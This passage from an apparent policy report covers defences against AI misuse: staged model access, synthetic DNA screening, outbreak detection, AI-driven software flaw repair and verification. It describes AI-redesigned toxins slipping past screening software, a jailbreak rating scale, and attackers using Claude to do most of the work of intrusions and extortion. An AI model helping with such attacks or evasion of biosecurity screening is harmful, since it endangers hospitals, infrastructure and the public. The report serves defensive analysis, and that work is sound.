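They would rather invest in resilience, for example by paying people to find software flaws and helping hospitals and schools test their defences. As a precedent, they cite tools that for years have found software flaws faster than any human could. Developers made these tools freely available, and defenders gained a great deal from them. The US government also once restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of secure online shopping and banking.

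Supporters of restriction reply that a delay of even a few months can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model. The history of the internet gives some support to this view. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers briefly had the advantage when viruses and worms first spread online, and that teenagers could knock major websites offline. Defenders eventually caught up, but a delay would have been most useful before they did.

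The two sides partly agree. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if done well. They mainly object to making restriction the principal defence. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government often does badly, whereas a restriction may need only one decision by the executive.

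This is a strong argument for short, planned delays during which defenders get the model first. The argument for restricting a model indefinitely is much weaker, because the benefit shrinks as other models catch up, while legitimate users still lack access. A delay that also keeps the model from defenders is even harder to justify.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that could check security claims and impose proportionate remedies, including ones between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. In June, such an agency might have ordered Anthropic to widen the safety margin for cybersecurity while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running. That would have frustrated some programmers but spared most other users. If testers had found a universal jailbreak, a full suspension would have been easier to defend.

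Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that only reproduces what weaker models can already do would score low on the first measure. A scale agreed before the June dispute would have given both sides something more definite to argue about.

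### Models that anyone can download

Staged access works only while the developer controls the model. Published weights come without the classifiers, the 30-day record or the vetting.

Open-weight models are therefore the main gap in these restrictions, and American export controls have not closed it. Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that open-weight models have so far avoided export controls because nobody can practically contain a model once it is published. The United States has even less control over weights that a Chinese company publishes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home.

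If officials treat hosted models much more strictly than published ones, some users will move to models with fewer safeguards. In June the government shut down a hosted model that had classifiers and monitoring, while people could still download models that had neither. A developer may also find it easier to publish its weights than to vet customers and check their nationality.

A developer can still stage an open-weight release by giving defenders the model before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but this only delays unrestricted access. Anthropic's safeguards against distillation may also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities a little.

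Defences against the later stages of an attack can work no matter who controls the model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, even with a very capable model. Governments and suppliers can make these harder to obtain.

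## Screening synthetic DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early

Many viral genomes are freely available online, but making a virus from one requires physical DNA, which most people order from a company. The company can check each order before it ships. If an attack succeeds anyway, hospitals and health agencies can limit the damage by noticing the outbreak early.

### Why DNA orders are a chokepoint

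DNA stores genetic instructions as a sequence of four chemical units called bases. A customer sends a DNA supplier the sequence they want as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and mails it. Researchers depend on this service for work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies.

Some dangerous viruses have short genomes. SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, has about 30,000 bases, while the human genome has 3 billion. In 2002, microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome from scratch. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Washington think tank IFP, puts the cost of the same material today at less than $1,000.

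Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening, wrote the guide, so they are not neutral about the value of screening. They and research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They concluded that synthetic DNA was the most promising, partly because almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires it. A DNA order also reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes does. The world has only about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, because long sequences are difficult to make accurately.

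An attacker needs more than DNA, and nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. IFP considers controlling access to live pathogens about as important as screening DNA orders, because someone who has a sample does not have to build the whole genome.

### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a new customer orders a gene 1,500 bases long. The supplier first checks who the customer is. Staff may confirm that their institution exists, look for the customer's earlier publications and search sanctions lists. They also consider whether the stated purpose makes sense.

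Software then compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the match is close enough, the software flags the order.

A flagged order may be legitimate. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily. Under that protocol, if an order's closest match is a sequence associated with a harmful pathogen, the company's own experts review it. They might find that a vaccine laboratory has a good reason to want the gene, or they might ask the customer for more information.

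If the concerns remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities. Otherwise, the refused customer can simply try another supplier. Records also help, since investigators may need to find out years later who bought a particular sequence.

Suppliers do not all agree on which DNA sequences are dangerous. No government has published a detailed enough list, so companies use different databases. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, software developers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk as a possible basis for a common standard.

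### Why careful firms are at a disadvantage

Harmless and dangerous microbes share many genes, often for routine jobs such as copying DNA, so screening software that looks for similar sequences produces false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated similarity to a pathogen or toxin sequence of concern.

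Someone has to examine each false alarm. Suppose a hypothetical supplier receives 10,000 orders a month and its software wrongly flags 3% of them. If an expert spends an hour on each of these 300 orders at $80 an hour, the supplier pays $24,000 a month to clear harmless orders. Some customers will also tire of waiting and go to a competitor.

Checking customers costs more than running screening software, some of which is free. A study cited by IFP found that a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted process cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would equal 7% to 20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

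The supplier pays these costs, but nearly all the benefit goes to the public. A company that screens carefully has higher prices or lower profits than one that doesn't, and in return it gets a slightly smaller chance of a pandemic that investigators might never trace to any supplier. This is why responsible suppliers have repeatedly asked governments to make screening mandatory.

For the public as a whole, the benefits of screening appear to exceed the costs. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. The estimate depends heavily on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how many attacks screening would stop, and nobody has good data on either.

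### AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software checks DNA orders for resemblance to known threats, but two proteins can do the same job without being much alike. AI design tools can suggest versions of a protein that differ considerably from the original and might still work. This is useful for designing medicines, but screening software may not recognise a redesigned toxin.

In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues investigated this weakness with several makers of screening software. *Science* published the final version in October 2025. The researchers used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and never made the proteins.

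Before any updates, some programs detected the redesigned versions reliably and others did not. The developers updated their software during the project, and the programs then detected an average of 97% of the versions that were more likely, according to computer predictions, to work like the original.

That average leaves out the versions rated less likely to work, and a supplier with below-average software would miss more than 3%. The predictions could also be wrong in either direction. IFP reports that when researchers made a few harmless proteins that had been redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. Attackers may find the weakness harder to exploit than the computer tests suggest. However, the study used design tools from around 2023, and newer ones may produce more proteins that work.

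A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), tested whether the updated programs could still recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of the sequence. Two of the four did so robustly with pieces as short as 50 bases, and upgrades improved the other two. Good software can therefore screen quite short orders, provided suppliers install it.

Developers are also working on software that predicts what a sequence does, so that screening could catch dangerous sequences that don't resemble a known threat. Google DeepMind has tried a different approach, SynthID Bio. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept for putting a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without damaging their function, which could help suppliers recognise where a sequence came from. An attacker could avoid the mark by using a design tool that doesn't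 add one.

### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaced a 2024 framework. Nucleic acids are DNA and the related molecule RNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 bases or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

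The 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test both suppliers and their software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

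The main weakness of the screening requirement is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier may screen everyone because that is simpler than sorting customers by funding, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to screen. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to every supplier that sells in the United States. Bills in both chambers could do this, but neither has passed.

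The policy could also be hard to carry out. Wang (2026), in *The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA* (in Chinese), relays a report from *Science* in which Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. A future president could weaken or cancel the policy without asking Congress.

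In the UK, screening is still voluntary. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* dates from October 2024 and applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country. In August 2026, ministers were considering a legal duty to screen, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The EU's draft European Biotech Act, which is not yet law, would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for DNA-making machines, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. National governments were still working on the text in September 2026, according to a list of documents held by the Austrian Parliament.

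China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents and bars individuals from owning them. The law doesn't require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, although regulators could add this requirement through detailed rules. Some leading Chinese suppliers belong to the industry consortium and screen voluntarily.

| Jurisdiction | Position in early December 2026 | Share of gene-length suppliers |
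|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding on federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 | 25% |
| China | No explicit screening duty in the Biosecurity Law; some suppliers screen voluntarily | 33% |
| EU | Duty proposed in the Biotech Act | 11% |
| UK and the rest of the world | Mostly voluntary; UK considering a law, New Zealand has a bill | 31% |

### How much of the supply screening covers

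The industry consortium has long said that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes, but that figure may overstate the protection they provide. Screening by large suppliers doesn't stop someone who orders from a small company that doesn't screen, so the share of companies that screen matters more than their share of sales. According to IFP, tests have repeatedly shown that a determined buyer could obtain hazardous sequences, including from some suppliers that claimed to screen.

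IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. If every American and EU supplier did so and nobody else did, coverage would be 36%. Adding China would bring it to 69%. If every supplier outside China screened, coverage would still be only 67%, so about two-fifths of Chinese suppliers would also have to screen to reach the target.

A simple model shows why partial coverage helps only a little at first. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an attacker picks suppliers at random and that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders wherever it is in use. After each refusal, the attacker has a 50% chance of giving up or being arrested, and otherwise tries again.

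| Suppliers that screen | Attackers who eventually get the DNA |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 20% to 50% stops another 19% of attackers, and raising it from 50% to 80% stops another 27%. If refusals had no consequences and attackers could try as often as they liked, all of them would eventually succeed at any level of coverage in the table, so reports to the police are essential.

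The model behind IFP's target is more elaborate but gives a similar result. Patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. The model also includes deterrence, since an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen may decide not to risk an order. To preserve that uncertainty, IFP opposes publishing lists of the companies that screen. Such lists would help honest customers choose a responsible supplier, but they would also show attackers which companies to avoid.

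American rules can increase screening coverage abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. In one case, a German supplier told IFP that it had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are another gap. The new American policy requires certified machines to run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised, but it applies only to new machines. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the older machines but doesn't require it. So far benchtop machines make fairly short sequences, which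 limits the danger, but they are improving.

Very short pieces of DNA are harder to control than gene-length DNA. Up to five times as many companies make them, and it is harder to tell what a short piece is for. No supplier can see what a customer has bought elsewhere, so suppliers would have to share information to notice a suspicious pattern of orders. Work on a shared system has begun.

Screening may become less useful as these techniques improve. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian write for Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They still expect better software and wider rules to work, but say they would fund other work instead if screening stopped being effective. Their willingness to do so makes their support for screening more credible, because their organisation has spent years promoting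 it.

### Noticing an outbreak early

Health agencies often learn about a new disease when doctors report an unusual group of patients. By then many people may be infected, especially if the first symptoms look like flu. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring.

An ordinary laboratory test detects one known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software sorts them by origin, so this method can find a virus nobody thought to look for, including one that someone has altered.

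Laboratories can use this method on wastewater, because infected people shed genetic material from many viruses into the sewers. One sample can cover a whole city, including people who have no symptoms or never see a doctor. But most of the material comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so a laboratory may have to read billions of fragments to find a few from a new virus.

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) estimates what share of the genetic material in sewage would come from SARS-CoV-2 if 1% of the local population caught it in a week. The estimates ranged from about four fragments in ten billion to about two in ten million across the studies analysed. The cost of reliable detection varies by a similar factor, so a city can't predict its own cost from another city's results. Laboratories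 can cut the cost more than twentyfold by first concentrating material from a chosen list of viruses, but then they may miss a virus that isn't on the list.

The alternative is to sequence samples from patients, which contain much more of the virus. In a trial in London intensive care units, Charalampous and colleagues (2024) got results in about seven hours, and sequencing detected 93% of the relevant infections that routine tests found. But this method only finds a new disease after it has made someone ill enough to go to hospital.

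Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023) modelled a national version in *Threat Net*. They estimated that a network covering 30% of American emergency departments would have a 95% chance of detecting a new virus similar to SARS-CoV-2 by the time 79 people in the country had caught it and ten of them had gone to an emergency department. The network would cost between $400 million and $800 million a year to run. A real network would probably be slower than the simulated one, because some hospitals would send samples late and officials would want to confirm a surprising result before raising an alarm.

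The value of an early alarm depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected at 79 infections grows to about 630 after 12 days and about 10,000 after four weeks. If health workers can trace and isolate the contacts of at most 1,000 infected people, they have about two weeks after the early alarm before the outbreak exceeds their capacity. If the alarm comes four weeks later, there are already too many cases to trace, and the government may have to close schools and workplaces instead.

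The same arithmetic applies to delays after sampling. If a sample takes a week to reach the laboratory and be analyzed, an outbreak that doubles every four days more than triples in that time. Paying for faster transport may therefore help as much as paying for more sequencing.

A network also has to keep false alarms rare. If it tests 1,000 patients a day and wrongly reports an unknown pathogen in one test in a thousand, it produces about one false alarm a day, and officials would soon start to ignore its alarms. A second test on the same sample can remove most of these errors, but it takes time.

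Early detection doesn't require cooperation from the attacker's country, the DNA supplier or the developer of any AI model. It also helps against natural epidemics, which makes the spending easier to justify. But it doesn't stop the first infections, and an alarm achieves little if hospitals lack protective equipment or the government hesitates. Gronvall calls DNA screening "only one of many tools" and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

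### How much AI helps novices

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research group. Active Site recruited 153 people with little experience of biology, gave some of them access to AI models from mid-2025, and had all of them do laboratory experiments for eight weeks. IFP, whose authors co-funded the trial, reports that the models did not substantially help people complete the full set of tasks needed to build a virus from scratch. But the group with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks.

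If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, a result favouring the AI group at least that strongly would happen by chance about once in 7,000 trials. But the tasks weren't independent, because the same people did many of them, so this figure overstates the strength of the evidence. The result still suggests that AI helped somewhat with single steps. That help may not have been enough for a novice to complete the whole process, where one failed step can ruin everything that follows.

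The models in the trial are now about 18 months old, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so a result from mid-2025 can't show that current models are safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The companies added the safeguards as a precaution, not because they had found that the models did provide such help.

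If AI makes more people capable of an attack, screening becomes more valuable but may not be enough. Suppose ten people a year could carry out an attack and screening stops half of them, leaving five. If AI triples the number of capable people and screening still stops half, 15 remain. Screening may also become less effective, because the same AI tools could help people evade it. Monrad and colleagues warn that, given what AI agents can now do, many current screening procedures may be inadequate unless they are updated further.

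The timing is also a problem. The American policy takes full effect in October 2027, ten months from now, while open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months in general ability. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that gap for biology, but if it is similar, anyone will be able to download a model as skilled in biology as today's best public models before the screening rules are fully in force.

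## Repairing software before attackers can exploit it

A cyberattack usually starts with tricking a person or exploiting a flaw in the target's software, and it requires no laboratory or DNA supplier. Repairing a flaw protects everyone who installs the repair, whichever AI model the attacker uses. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still do most of the work of getting repairs onto vulnerable machines.

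### From discovery to installation

Claude found a typical flaw in LibreOffice, a free office suite (Anthropic, 2026). When LibreOffice opened an encrypted PDF, it relied on the encryption key length given in the file. A false length could make the program write data outside the memory set aside for the key. Such errors can crash a program and sometimes let an attacker take over the computer.

After someone finds a flaw in a program, someone has to reproduce the error to confirm it and judge how serious it is. The finder then tells the program's maintainers privately and commonly gives them about 90 days before publishing the details. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch, then test and release it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the new version.

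AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws most. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. That is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it repaired in all of 2025.

AI can also draft patches, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to check that a patch removes the flaw without breaking something else. Luta Security, a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, thinks AI now produces vulnerability reports far faster than people can validate them and repair the flaws. According to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*, the extra reports are also overwhelming the CVE system and making its data less reliable.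 Security teams use this public catalogue to look up whether a known flaw affects them.

### Why the same tool serves attackers and defenders

To confirm a flaw, a researcher writes an input that triggers it. An attacker starts from the same input and develops it into a way to break in. A model that is good at confirming flaws can therefore do much of the attacker's work.

But defenders have to repair nearly all of a program's flaws, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a certain model can find, and an attacker uses the model to find five at random.

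| Flaws already repaired | Chance that at least one of the attacker's five still works |
|---|---|
| 50 | 97% |
| 90 | 42% |
| 99 | 5% |

The first 50 repairs make almost no difference in this example. Real searches are less random, which helps defenders. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, describes a flaw that another company, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. If different searchers tend to find the same flaws first, repairing those flaws removes much of what an attacker would find. The overlap also means an attacker may already know about a flaw that has not yet been patched.

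Defenders also have some advantages. A software company has the source code, can search it for flaws before releasing the program, and can protect millions of users with one patch. Early access to a model favours the defender if the patch reaches users before attackers get a similar model. A four-month lead is long enough for a browser that updates itself within days but too short for a hospital that updates its scanners once a year.

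Releasing a patch also lets attackers work out the flaw from it, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, and exploit that flaw against users who haven't yet installed the patch.

### What Project Glasswing has found and repaired

In Project Glasswing's first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. The public figures on repairs cover only the open-source software (software whose code anyone can read) that Anthropic searched with Claude models.

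| Step | Flaws by 2 November 2026 | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Users |

The outside firms reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those. Only 1,862 of the reports came through this review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, so some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to handle them.

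The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Since then, Anthropic has reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers have patched about 100, so the backlog has nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the current rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if new reports stopped.

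Anthropic doesn't publish the typical delay between a report and a patch, but its totals put a lower limit on it. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws (61%) would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

These figures probably overstate the danger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Of five flaws reported in the widely used program curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Maintainers may reasonably leave minor flaws for later, and they may have released some patches that Anthropic doesn't know about.

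The quality of the data is another problem. In early September, Garrity found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in the detailed ledger behind it. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. In June, the security expert Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check.

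The ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the details and releases the details later. Anyone can then check that the two match. This makes it hard for Anthropic to invent or alter a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

Anthropic plans to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. That seems right, because more than 4,000 reports are waiting for a patch, and paying a maintainer to work full-time would probably do more good than another large search.

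### The federal clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, which also set up the early-access framework, directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The order (Federal Register, 2026) describes a voluntary body that coordinates searches for flaws, validates them and helps decide which repairs come first. The government calls it Gold Eagle.

Suppose five companies use similar models to search the same web server software, and each reports the same 40 flaws. The maintainers would receive 200 reports. A clearinghouse could merge them into 40, discard the false alarms and pass on the most urgent reports first. It could then tell banks and hospitals which patches to install soonest.

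It is hard to tell how much of this Gold Eagle has done. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July and said it had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. In August the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched software to screen and organise reports, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). As of early December, the government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received or how many repairs have followed.

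Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts told Geller that the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

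Companies also have to be willing to share what they find. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that getting them to take part could be one of the biggest challenges. A list of unrepaired flaws in American banks' software would be very useful to thieves and foreign spies, and at the launch the government had not explained how it would protect such data.

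The companies have some reason to worry. In 2017 attackers used a tool leaked from the NSA to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The order also gives the NSA a role in forming the clearinghouse, and the agency has an interest in leaving some flaws unfixed so it can use them for spying.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) prefers to leave disclosure to companies and researchers, partly because a state clearinghouse could give officials too much insight into private code. It cites Glasswing as a success for the decentralised approach. But Glasswing also shows the weakness of that approach, since thousands of flaws still need fixing by maintainers who may lack the time and money to do it. Gold Eagle won't solve that problem either unless it gets maintainers some help.

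### Machine-checked proofs

Testing only shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input of a given kind. Until recently, this was too slow for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years proving that seL4, the core of a small operating system, was correct.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the usual defences are no longer enough because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs.

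The libraries already had "fuzzing" tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI* (2026, in Russian) reports that the researchers automatically turned these tests into mathematical statements. Claude then had to prove that each test program could not crash with a memory error on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

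The proofs total about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, so a separate program called Rocq checks every step and rejects a proof if Claude has made a mistake. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

A proof of this kind rules out a large and dangerous class of flaws, including the one in LibreOffice, for the code it covers. The guarantee has several limits:

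- It covers the library as the test program uses it. Another program could call the same library in a way the test never does.
- It covers code compiled for RISC-V chips. Most personal computers and servers use x86 chips, which run different machine code.
- It covers test programs that do one thing at a time, so it doesn't rule out errors that appear only when several parts of a program run at once.
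- It covers memory errors. Claude also found a flaw in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let attackers bypass the login and become administrators, and a program can have a flaw like that without any memory error.

Researchers are already working on the chip problem. On 30 October, the security companies Zellic and V12 published a machine-checked proof covering a Linux program's whole run on an x86 chip. The companies believe it is the first of its kind (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

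Deciding what to prove is harder to automate. In *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), two staff members at a verification company argue that the difficult part is now writing the specification, the exact statement of what a program should do. If a login page's specification omits the rule that a wrong password must fail, the page can be proven to meet its specification and still let anyone in.

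Verified code also has to work with unverified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over the past decade its developers repeatedly found bugs in the unverified parts around verified code, while large verified parts stayed free of them. Proofs also protect only the people who use the verified version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists lack of adoption as a barrier that cheaper proofs may not remove.

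### Hospitals, small utilities and old devices

WannaCry shows how much damage an attack can do when a patch has been released but many users haven't installed it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited about two months before the attack. The UK's National Audit Office later found that the attack had disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, and that most of the infected machines had not been updated.

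Hospitals have understandable reasons to be slow to update software. The manufacturer may have to approve any change to the software on a computer that controls a scanner, and staff can't restart that computer while a patient is in the scanner. A small water utility may have nobody whose main job is security, and its managers may not know which programs its pumps depend on.

Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But a model that finds flaws is of limited use to a hospital that can't change its suppliers' software. The hospital may benefit more from a technician who installs existing updates, keeps offline copies of its records and disconnects machines that don't need to be online.

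Abandoned software has no maintainer to receive a report. By 2 November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports, or 29%. Many of these maintainers may just be busy, but some projects probably no longer have one. An AI could write a patch for an abandoned program, and a volunteer could publish a repaired copy. Each user would still have to learn about the new copy and switch to it.

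Some devices can't be updated because the manufacturer has gone out of business or never built a way to do it. Their owners can put them behind a separate computer that lets through only the traffic they need, which keeps many attackers away but leaves the flaw in place. The lasting solution is to replace the devices, which can take a decade or more for expensive medical or industrial equipment. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to have a plan for security updates, but it does little for older devices.

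### The cost of hurried repair

Installing every patch immediately is dangerous too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and made hospitals postpone operations.

The subject came up again when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA between 11 and 17 November 2026. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

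The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That is the only one of these outages that officials are reported to have blamed on such patching, so the outages as a group aren't evidence that faster repair is causing computer outages across the country.

Organisations can limit the damage from a faulty patch by installing it in stages. A hospital group might update 1% of its computers on the first day and the rest two days later if nothing breaks. But if attackers need only a day to work out from the patch which flaw it fixes, they can exploit that flaw on the other 99% before those computers are updated. The right delay depends on how serious the flaw is and whether anyone is already exploiting it.

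### Whether attack or defence is ahead

Criminals and spies were already using AI in real attacks in 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand payment. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, although some of the passwords it reported obtaining were invalid.

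These cases are a minimum count of AI-assisted crimes. Anthropic could detect them because the attackers used a model on its own servers. Nobody can monitor people this way when they run open-weight models on their own computers. The models available now are also much better at hacking than the ones used in those attacks.

There is more evidence on defence, but most of it measures work done. The 629 patches and 123 verified libraries are real improvements, though nobody knows how many break-ins they have prevented. Attackers might never have found some of the flaws, and might have switched to others when those were closed. The number of patches therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the 17 victims of extortion.

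A fair comparison would track the number of successful break-ins at similar organisations over several years, how many of them used a flaw that already had a patch, and how quickly attackers acted after the patch was released. Even then, a rise in reported break-ins could partly reflect better detection.

The overall balance between attackers and defenders is therefore still unclear, and it probably varies a great deal between targets. Firefox's developers can search their own code with the best models and send a patch to most users within days, so they may well be gaining on attackers. A small utility with a 15-year-old pump controller is probably losing ground, because attackers have better tools and the controller still has the same flaws.

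## Marking and detecting AI-generated content

Software repairs protect computers, but AI can also do harm by deceiving people. A fake video of a finance minister announcing that banks will close tomorrow could start a bank run without exploiting any software flaw. Viewers would be harder to fool if they could check the video's provenance, meaning where it came from and any changes made to it.

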